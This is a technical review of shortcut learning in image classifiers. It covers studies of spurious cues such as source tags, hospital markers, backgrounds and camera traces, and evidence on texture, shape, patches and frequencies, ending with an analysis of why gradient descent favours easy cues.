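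The researchers traced each prediction back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the final score among the units of each layer in turn until every pixel has a share. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector model. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source, which researchers had not noticed in almost a decade of using the collection.

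Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the tag's effect by editing images, which was not done in the dumbbell case. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". This is about as strong as evidence gets that the Fisher vector model used the tag. The model may still have learned something about horses, since four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. When the researchers grouped the heatmaps by similarity, two groups centred on the tag, a third on hurdles and other riding equipment, and a fourth on the horse and its rider.

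The neural network also used a shortcut, which the researchers had introduced while preparing the data. The network accepted only square images, so they padded the others at the edges, which gave photographs of aeroplanes plain blue borders. Nobody had noticed the network using these borders when looking through the heatmaps one at a time, but the grouping procedure revealed it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

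Chest X-rays can also contain signs of which hospital they came from, and a classifier can use these to predict pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays, drawing on 158,323 images from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2 percent) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2 percent), so knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

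A network trained to identify which of the two hospitals an image came from was right for more than 99.9 percent of images, but this doesn't show that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses that information. A pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two, and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. The drop might have had other causes, so Zech and colleagues resampled the training images to control how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, performance carried over to Indiana. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, performance rose on images from the two training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Resampling changed the correlation between hospital and pneumonia while leaving the rest of the set-up much the same, so it gives stronger evidence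 than the drop between hospitals that the network used the hospital as a cue.

### The husky and the tank

Two of the most popular examples of shortcut learning don't belong on the list of discoveries. The first is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built this flawed classifier for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME. They selected 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions the classifier alongside the horses with copyright tags, as a predictor that would fail in the real world.

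Researchers tested whether people would notice that a classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study is good evidence that explanations can help people catch a bad classifier, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

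The second story concerns a military neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks, until someone realised that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. No one has produced a documented source for it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects versions that differ on the weather, the country and the outcome, and traces none of them to an actual experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of shortcut learning, although the X-rays show that something similar could easily have happened.

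### Searching all of ImageNet

Finding cases one at a time can't show how common the problem is, so Singla and Feizi searched more systematically in *Salient ImageNet* (2022). They used a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the units of such networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each class, they chose the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's score. Paid workers looked at the photographs that activated each unit most, with the active region highlighted, and judged whether that region lay on the main object or on something else. The researchers called units "core" if the region was on the main object and "spurious" if it was not.

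The work began with 232 classes, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for all 1,000. People judged 630 of 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit to be spurious. With five units per class, these pairs must involve at least 126 classes. The remaining pairs, about 87 percent, were classed as core, meaning that the unit responded to the object itself. These units are not necessarily detectors of object parts, since a unit that responds to fur or a patch of paint would also count as core.

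Features outside the object are not always harmful. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues applied a stricter criterion, calling a feature harmful only if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. They collected 75 photographs for each of 100 such features, showing the feature without the object. Graffiti, for example, could produce the answer "freight car", and a bird feeder the answer "hummingbird". This test is similar to the one with the tag on the Ferrari, but it uses real photographs and is much larger in scale.

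Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, found the same two examples, graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, by examining the internal features of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the network's computation across several layers using a small number of active features. The transcoder's weights can be used to estimate how strongly one feature influences another. For a given class, they compared this influence with how often the two features are active together in photographs of that class. A feature that has a strong influence but is rarely present is suspicious, because the network relies on something that most examples of the object lack.

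The agreement between two different methods is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues illustrate the procedure on only those two classes, and a person still has to name each feature from the images that activate it. The procedure would also wrongly classify an arm feature as causal if nearly every photograph of a dumbbell included an arm, because the feature would be both influential and usually present. The researchers drew photographs from three collections to reduce this problem, but that helps only if the misleading cue accompanies the object less often in some collections than in others.

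Their interventions give some reason to trust the influence estimates. Setting the ten most influential features for a class to their average values lowered the ImageNet transformer's accuracy from 70 to 44 percent, averaged over 50 classes, while doing the same to random features lowered it only to 66 percent. They also tried to remove a known shortcut in Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers pasted birds onto scenery so that water birds usually appear over water. A simple classifier on top of CLIP recognised only 48 percent of the water birds shown on land. Suppressing the features associated with the scenery raised this to 71 percent, but lowered accuracy for land birds on land by three points.

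The kind of analysis that found the graffiti can also find object parts. For one photograph of a school bus, Chen and colleagues traced CLIP's prediction through features for colours and textures, then features they named "wheels" and "windows", and finally one for the bus. This is a single example, and people chose the feature names by looking at images.

All of these searches look for one cue at a time, or one summary for each class. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that an average over a whole collection can hide several shortcuts that each affect some of the images. Their audit uses three networks: the one under suspicion, one trained to predict the suspected attribute (such as the scenery in Waterbirds), and a reference network trained for the original task on data in which that attribute is roughly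 balanced. It then works as follows:

1. Divide an image into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to each network. Call the three lists of ranks *u* (suspect), *v* (attribute) and *w* (reference).
2. Subtract from *u* and from *v* whatever a straight-line fit on *w* predicts.
3. Correlate the two remainders. A high value means that the suspect network and the attribute network emphasise the same places, beyond what the task explains.
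4. Record how much each square contributes to this correlation, do the same for the agreement between the suspect and the reference network, and group images with similar patterns.

Across five collections, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and faces, this produced several distinct groups within a single collection, with different error rates. An auditor could start with the groups that have the highest error rates. Achara and colleagues also intervened in the networks by suppressing the shortcut regions and amplifying the task regions, which generally narrowed the accuracy gaps between subgroups. But the audit requires labels for the attribute, so it maps a shortcut that someone already suspects. And because the correlation also counts squares that both networks rank low, the network didn't necessarily rely on a highlighted square.

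### Cues that persist in current vision models

Particular models from the 2010s used the arms, the tags and the blue borders, and there is no reason to assume that a current network does. However, the background and traces left by the camera do persist as cues in the large vision models that researchers examined in 2026.

*Invisible Shortcuts* examines the faint patterns that cameras and software leave in pixels, for instance through JPEG compression. Certain subjects tend to go with certain equipment. In 40 million captioned web photographs with camera data, pictures of football had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. These links can be very weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and compression settings was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Even so, networks trained on the larger version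 were consistently more sensitive to such patterns.

Those networks also differ in how much data they saw, so the researchers directly varied the link between class and compression. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, recompressed a chosen share of its images with that setting, and gave the rest random settings. As the share grew, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell on ordinary test images and rose on test images compressed by the same scheme, which shows that the network was using compression as a shortcut.

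With natural data the effect is much milder. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the compression settings were easiest to decode from the middle layers and harder to decode from the deeper ones, so the network seems to discard much of this information before it classifies the image. *Invisible Shortcuts* measured the effect of what remains by matching an image's compression to either the correct class or the wrong ones and recording how much accuracy changed. CLIP and similar models trained on captions were among the most sensitive. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, was among the least sensitive but was still affected.

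Varying colour, blurring images and sometimes removing colour during training made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to camera traces. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects also rose, from 26.4 to 30.0 percent. These changes also discourage the model from relying on colour, which doesn't help it recognise sketches, so the gain may not be due to the reduced sensitivity to camera traces.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested how backgrounds affect 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and inserted objects from 918 classes. They ranked the pairings of object and background by how far the inserted object's class was from that of the original object. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, including CLIP, which was trained on captions. The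 drop from the nearest pairs to the farthest was 9 to 19 percentage points.

Two classes count as close if ten standard image classifiers use similar weights to recognise them. Measuring distance with classifiers could be circular, so Bersch and colleagues also derived distances from other vision models and found the same decline in accuracy. They did not find it with distances based on the meanings of words. Accuracy therefore depends on how similar the background's class is to the object's class as measured by vision models, which isn't quite the same as whether the scene makes sense to a person. Natural scenery mostly hurt recognition of unrelated objects, while some backgrounds, more often man-made ones, had the opposite effect.

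One vision transformer misclassified some images even though many individual patches indicated the correct object. A simple procedure that gave these patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. Most of the decline in accuracy, however, came from images in which few patches indicated the correct object.

Bersch and colleagues also tested the two sources of evidence separately. Six representative models identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. With the object alone on a plain or noisy background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Current models therefore use the background as a cue but rely mostly on the object. The test doesn't show whether they recognize the object by its parts, its outline or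 just its surface.

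## Can a classifier do well without seeing an object's shape or parts?

Current classifiers rely more on the object than on its background, but they might still use only the object's surface or a few scattered details. Several groups have tested this by withholding information from a network and measuring how well it classifies images.

### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that has no information about how the pieces of an object fit together. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which they replaced many of the filters that combine neighbouring positions with filters that cover a single position. Even the units in its last convolutional layer therefore respond to a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, in an image 224 pixels across. The network classifies an image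 in four steps:

1. It turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. It multiplies this list by one set of weights per class, which gives the evidence that the patch supplies for each class.
3. It averages the evidence for each class over all the patches.
4. It turns the averages into probabilities.

If a model classifies an image by averaging the evidence from its patches, the position of each patch doesn't affect the result. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

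Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring labels out of 1,000. With patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2 percent of the image, the BagNet reached 87.6 percent top-5 accuracy. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 70.0 percent for 9-pixel patches and 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. So on ImageNet, the information visible only in a larger view, including the outline of most objects, adds about five percentage points to the accuracy reached with 33-pixel patches.

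BagNets average the evidence from all patches, so Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches had supplied it. For "tench", the strongest evidence often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, since people hold the fish up for the photograph. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer, and lettering for a book jacket, even when it was on a T-shirt. But some of the most useful patches showed parts of the object. The model detected flamingos by their beaks, and eyes and legs were important for animals in general. A beak can fit into a 33-pixel square, so BagNets show only that a classifier can do without the arrangement of parts. The 9-pixel version is harder to reconcile with the parts assumption, because few parts would be recognisable at that size.

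Some ordinary networks behave more like BagNets than others. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that keeps local patterns but destroys the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, although people find such images much harder to recognize. They also masked several squares of an image, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking all the squares equals the sum of the effects of masking each one, provided they are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks.

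In a third test, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet rated most important and recorded the probability that another network still gave to its leading class. This probability averaged 0.15 for VGG-16 and 0.37 for the much deeper ResNet-152. The BagNet's ratings predicted what mattered in ResNet-152 better than four popular attribution methods that had access to ResNet-152. Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks outperform the older patch-counting methods mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. This explanation fits VGG-16 well, but in their own measurements, relations between distant parts of the image seem to matter more for the deeper networks.

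### One pixel in twenty

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, discarded most of the image instead of its layout. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 32 pixels across, in ten classes. For each photograph they looked for the fewest pixels that would keep the network confident:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by replacing it with an average value, and record how much the network's confidence in its prediction falls.
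2. Permanently mask the pixel that matters least.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain, which ranks them all.
4. Starting from the pixels that survived longest, keep just enough to give a confidence of at least 99 percent.

On average, less than 5 percent of an image, or about 50 pixels, was enough for the network to classify it. When Carter and colleagues kept only the top 5 percent of pixels in every test image, a ResNet18 classified 94.8 percent of the images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent when it had the full photographs. Four people sorted 100 of the reduced images into the ten classes and got 19.2 percent right, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing and about 94 percent for people shown full photographs. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where pixels that are strong evidence for a class to the network look meaningless to people.

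A set of pixels that is enough for a prediction may not be what the network uses when given the whole photograph. The search for these sets also favours pixels that suit one particular network. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, correctly classified just 25.8 percent of the pixel sets found for the first.

To test whether the remnants carry real information about the class, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remnants alone. These networks classified 95.0 percent of the remnants of test images correctly, and the researchers conclude that the remnants contain valid statistical signals. However, the pixels in the test images had also been selected to support the first network's prediction, which was usually right, so the pattern of surviving pixels could reveal the label regardless of their colours. In a control experiment that avoids this problem,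 Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks on a random 5 percent of the pixels. These networks still reached 51 percent accuracy, five times the rate for guessing.

The results for ImageNet were similar. Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed on average 9 percent of an image's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence. These pixels were often near the edge of the image, away from the object, such as in the sky for a traffic light.

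Relying on so few pixels seems to make classifiers more prone to error. A network needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on the CIFAR-10 photographs it misclassified than on those it got right. When Carter and colleagues randomly dropped a fifth of the pixels from every image, a ResNet18's accuracy fell by one point on clean photographs but rose by about five on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones.

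### Learning from labels that look wrong

Networks can also use patterns that people can't see, unlike the details in the work on BagNets and overinterpretation, which people can see but would not find sufficient to identify an object. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people notice no difference but a network misclassifies them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations change real properties of the image, which predict the class but are too faint for people to perceive. Many researchers had treated the errors as flaws of the network.

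Ilyas and colleagues define a feature *f* as any function that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, so it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if the average of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) stays above zero even when an opponent chooses the most damaging small change *δ* for every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so they see no reason why a network should rely on ears or a tail rather than an invisible pattern that predicts equally well.

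Their main experiment tests whether such patterns exist:

1. Train an ordinary network on a collection of photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
3. Alter the pixels slightly until the network classifies the picture as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
4. Save the altered picture with the label "cat".
5. Do the same for every training photograph, so that the labels of the new collection look wrong to people.
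6. Train a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
7. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The table gives the new network's percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class either at random for each picture or by a fixed rule that, for example, assigns the target class "cat" to every picture of a dog.

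| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, target class by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The 43.7 percent accuracy in the last row is lower but more convincing, because the visible features pointed to the wrong answers. Under the fixed rule, visibly dog-like features predicted "cat" during training, so a network that had learned from them would have labelled ordinary dogs as cats.

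Only the invisible alteration linked the pictures to their labels in a way that could help with ordinary photographs, so it must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Some valid cues are thus invisible to people, and a network can classify well above chance using them alone. This result doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on such cues when it can also use ears and tails.

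In a published reply, Gabriel Goh suggested that the alterations might also shift visible features slightly towards the target class. He found that this could account for a small amount of accuracy when the target is random, but it can't explain the result under the fixed rule. Goh also noted that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is loose, because a visible feature mixed with meaningless noise can meet it. Ilyas and colleagues answered that a network trained on such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

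Another objection is that, contrary to the paper's title, some adversarial examples don't depend on predictive patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn anything useful for ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples of both kinds, those that depend on predictive patterns and those that don't, may exist. The objection limits what their theory explains about adversarial examples, but it doesn't undermine the relabelling experiment.

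*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the invisible features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. It concludes that they fail this test. The test is stricter than predicting a label, so features that fail it could still be valid cues for a classifier.

### Frequency shortcuts

Researchers can isolate some cues more easily by writing an image as a sum of wave patterns, called frequencies, each with a particular fineness and direction. Coarse waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fine ones carry sharp edges and detailed texture. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of that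 class, ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose, and kept the top 5 percent. Then they filtered the test images of all ten classes to keep only these frequencies.

A ResNet18 recognised 96 percent of the zebras in full photographs and 80 percent in images filtered to keep only the zebra frequencies. It also labelled 12 percent of the filtered images from other classes as zebras. It classified a picture of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with more than 99 percent confidence, which suggests that it relied on the stripes and made little use of the animal's shape.

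But these sets of frequencies don't always correspond to texture. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on images whose original textures they had replaced with painting styles. It recognised 98 percent of Siamese cats from their top frequencies, but also labelled 55 percent of the filtered images from other classes as Siamese cats. The researchers attribute this shortcut to shape, so a network that uses shape can still be using a very crude rule.

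A more thorough search finds more of these shortcuts. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) tested combinations of frequencies instead of single ones. For six of the same ten classes, they found sets of frequencies that were enough to recognise at least 60 percent of the images in each class. The older method had found such sets for two classes. The new method was also fast enough to run on all of ImageNet, and it found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. The most extreme case was the class "window screen". A ResNet18 recognised 66 percent of the full photographs but 94 percent of the filtered ones, presumably because the filter kept the mesh and removed whatever had misled the network.

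Both papers use "shortcut" for any small set of frequencies that is enough to identify a class. Under the definition that requires failure on a shifted test, many of these sets would count as shortcuts for some shifts but not others. The 2025 experiments show that networks did better on the affected classes than on other classes when the photographs were noisy or blurred, and worse when the test images were cartoons, paintings or toys. A strong frequency cue also doesn't stop a network from learning other things. The model with the most affected classes, a hybrid of convolutional network and transformer, classified 57.7 percent of corrupted images correctly, compared with 48.9 percent for a ResNet50 with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

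### Cat shape, elephant skin

The best-known claim in this area is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture. Geirhos and colleagues presented it as an alternative to what they call the shape hypothesis, in which networks assemble objects from parts.

Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but this could have been because the networks had never encountered such pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images with contradictory shape and texture cues. They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They then combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. A ResNet-50 classified one of the results, a cat with the skin of an elephant, as an Indian elephant with 64 percent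 confidence.

Among answers that matched one of the two categories in the picture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The four networks chose it between 17.2 percent (VGG-16) and 42.9 percent (AlexNet) of the time, with ResNet-50 at 22.1 percent. Both people and networks also gave many answers that matched neither category, which these figures leave out.

The preference for texture depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81 percent of the time. Its top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6 percent, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4 percent on the repainted ones. BagNets could not adapt in the same way. When the researchers both trained and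 tested on repainted images, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of 10.0 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for the full ResNet-50. Small patches are enough for ImageNet because its photographs keep their natural textures.

### Objections to the conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that this experiment doesn't show which cue a network needs, because when two cues conflict the network may follow one just because it is more conspicuous. They also found that the "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline from the object it came from, and that it covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes of the 16 categories, which may have encouraged them to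 attend to shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that a ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 percent. A rise in the score can mean that the network has become worse at texture and no better at shape. Restricting the answers to a few categories also makes the networks look better than they are. When ImageNet-trained networks could choose among all their labels, their answers matched the shape in 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent. People also had trouble with the images and often disagreed about the textures.

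Kim and colleagues replaced the mixed images with separate ones, showing either pure shapes of classes such as clocks and hourglasses or pure textures of classes such as strawberries and brain coral. They scored each image as 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all labels, so a correct label in second place scores 1/2. They then averaged the scores separately for shapes and textures. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 is almost evenly balanced, with texture contributing 0.49 of the total, compared with 0.77 on the mixed images. However, the shapes and textures belong to different classes, so the balance doesn't show which cue the network would use for any one object.

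### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They started with 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly images that a ResNet50 classified with high confidence. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but tends to keep edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose from written category names or pressed a separate button if they couldn't make it out.

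The table gives accuracy on the changed images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
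| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet50 with basic training kept about 80 percent of its accuracy when the researchers reduced texture, but only 28 percent when they disrupted local shape. With a newer training recipe, the same architecture kept 62 percent when local shape was disrupted, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65 percent. The weakness therefore isn't inherent in convolutional networks, but newer training doesn't always remove it. EfficientNet, another convolutional network with a modern recipe, kept only 24 percent.

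Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the interventions differ in strength. By the paper's own measurements, a very similar smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture in the image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle even if it didn't rely more on shape.

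How much a network relies on each cue also depends on the kind of image. In the same framework, networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when the researchers reduced texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. The reliance on texture is unsurprising for classes such as fields and residential areas, which have no characteristic outline. Results for photographs of everyday objects may therefore not hold for classifiers in general.

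### What shuffled tiles reveal about parts

The result for local shape partly supports the parts assumption. Burgert and colleagues define local shape as shape at the level of parts, and a network that recognised cars by their wheels and windows would become much less accurate if the wheels were cut up. They also tested ordinary photographs with two of the three cues (shape, texture and colour) weakened at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to zero when only colour remained. This would be hard to explain if the networks recognised little more than textures such as fur and stripes.

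However, a network that does not detect parts would also do worse on shuffled images. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches, for example, ignores how its patches are arranged. In a 224-pixel image, the tiles are about 75 pixels wide on the 3 × 3 grid and about 37 pixels wide on the 6 × 6 grid. A 33-pixel patch placed at random lies within a single tile with a probability of 4/9 on the coarse grid, but only 1/36 on the fine one. Seams would therefore run through about 97 percent of the patches on the fine grid, and the BagNet would probably do badly too. The fall from 83 to 28 percent is consistent with a network that uses wheels, but also with one that uses any kind of pattern a few dozen pixels wide.

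Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that cutting and shuffling also creates straight edges that don't occur in photographs. They note that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, for example by blanking out squares. Newer networks may therefore do better partly because they were trained on similarly altered images.

The coarse grid, with tiles of 75 pixels, leaves many parts intact but in the wrong places, yet people kept 96.5 percent of their accuracy. A network that ignores the arrangement of parts therefore does not necessarily work differently from people, at least when the categories are as easy to tell apart as cars and cats.

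*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of an image's pieces. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed once in 81 attempts. BagNets scored close to chance, which suggests that the seams between tiles don't reveal the answer.

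Two vision transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, about 75 percent, but the one trained on ImageNet labels scored 24 percent on this test, while the one trained on images and their captions, from the SigLIP family, scored 78 percent. Training on repainted images, which strongly raises the preference for shape in the conflict test, had little or no effect on this score. Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches each patch could draw on in the middle layers of the transformer DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when they allowed only immediate neighbours, but hardly changed when they allowed only more distant patches.

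Some current models therefore combine information across the whole object, as a car detector based on finding windows above wheels would also need to. But the tiles are arbitrary squares, not object parts. The same tile might form part of the wolf's ear in one picture and the elephant's leg in the other, so a successful model has to interpret it by its surroundings. A model could pass the test using the overall outline, without representing ears or legs.

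### Models that combine vision and language

Training on captions seems to bring networks closer to people in these tests. CLIP comes within about three points of the human figures in every column of the table above. On local shape, for example, it kept 75.8 percent of its accuracy and people kept 76.3 percent. Kim and colleagues also found that the models they tested from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, preferred shape to texture. DINOv2 did too, although it learned without captions, so captions aren't necessary for this preference. In both families, more accurate models were more sensitive to both shape and texture.

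In models that answer questions about images in words, the preference for shape or texture also depends on the question. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) showed such models pictures with conflicting cues and asked them to identify either the shape or the texture. The wording changed the answers but had little effect on accuracy. Neutral questions often gave results similar to those for shape questions, while texture questions changed the answers more. Since one model can answer either way, it must have information about both cues, and a single percentage for its "bias" depends on both the model and the question.

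These models may still have trouble recognising objects from shape alone. *BareBones* (2026) tested a range of them, including GPT-4.1, on silhouettes, which have no colour or surface detail. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy a "Texture Bias Cliff", implying that the models rely on texture. But a silhouette also removes every part inside the outline, such as a car's windows or an animal's eyes, so a model that relied on parts would lose accuracy too. GPT-4.1 is also no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

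## Why does training settle on one cue and not another?

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so a texture, a background and a wheel are equally useful if they separate the labels equally well. But networks with different designs and starting weights often settle on the same cue, so the choice isn't random. The cue they settle on isn't always the most reliable one.

### An easy cue and a reliable cue

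Suppose a network has to separate two equally common classes. An easy cue, such as background colour, indicates the correct class in 90 percent of the training images. A hard cue, such as the object's shape, does so in 98 percent, and the two cues' errors are independent. Relying on the hard cue alone would therefore give higher accuracy than relying on the easy cue alone, and it would also allow a lower cross-entropy loss. The loss starts at 0.69 per image, when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The easy cue alone can lower it to −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or about 0.33, and the hard cue alone can lower it to about 0.10.

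Gradient descent, however, takes whichever small step lowers the loss fastest, without comparing these finished rules. Imagine a model that multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results, and suppose the easy cue's signal is ten times as large as the hard one's. A larger signal makes the weight change faster and also makes each change in the weight affect the score more, so the factor of ten counts twice. At the start, the easy cue's contribution to the score grows about 83 times as fast as the hard cue's (100 × 0.80 / 0.96, where 0.80 and 0.96 are each cue's share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of similar form for a simplified network, in which a strong enough spurious cue leads early in training even though it is sometimes wrong.

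Once the network has learned the easy cue, it has less error left to learn from. Each image pushes on the score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start, 1 − *p* is 0.5 for every image. Suppose the easy cue indicates the correct class for nine tenths of the images, and the network learns to give that class a probability of 0.9. Then 1 − *p* is 0.1 for those images and 0.9 for the rest, an average of 0.18, so the push towards the hard cue has fallen by 64 percent. If the network then memorises the remaining tenth of the images, the push disappears, although the network will still get about 10 percent of new images wrong.

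In the simple weighted sum, which can't memorise, the delay is temporary. With enough training, the size of the easy cue's contribution approaches log(0.90/0.10), or 2.2, and the hard cue's approaches log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, so the sum follows the hard cue whenever the two disagree. Relying on the worse cue first doesn't by itself explain why a finished network would still rely on it.

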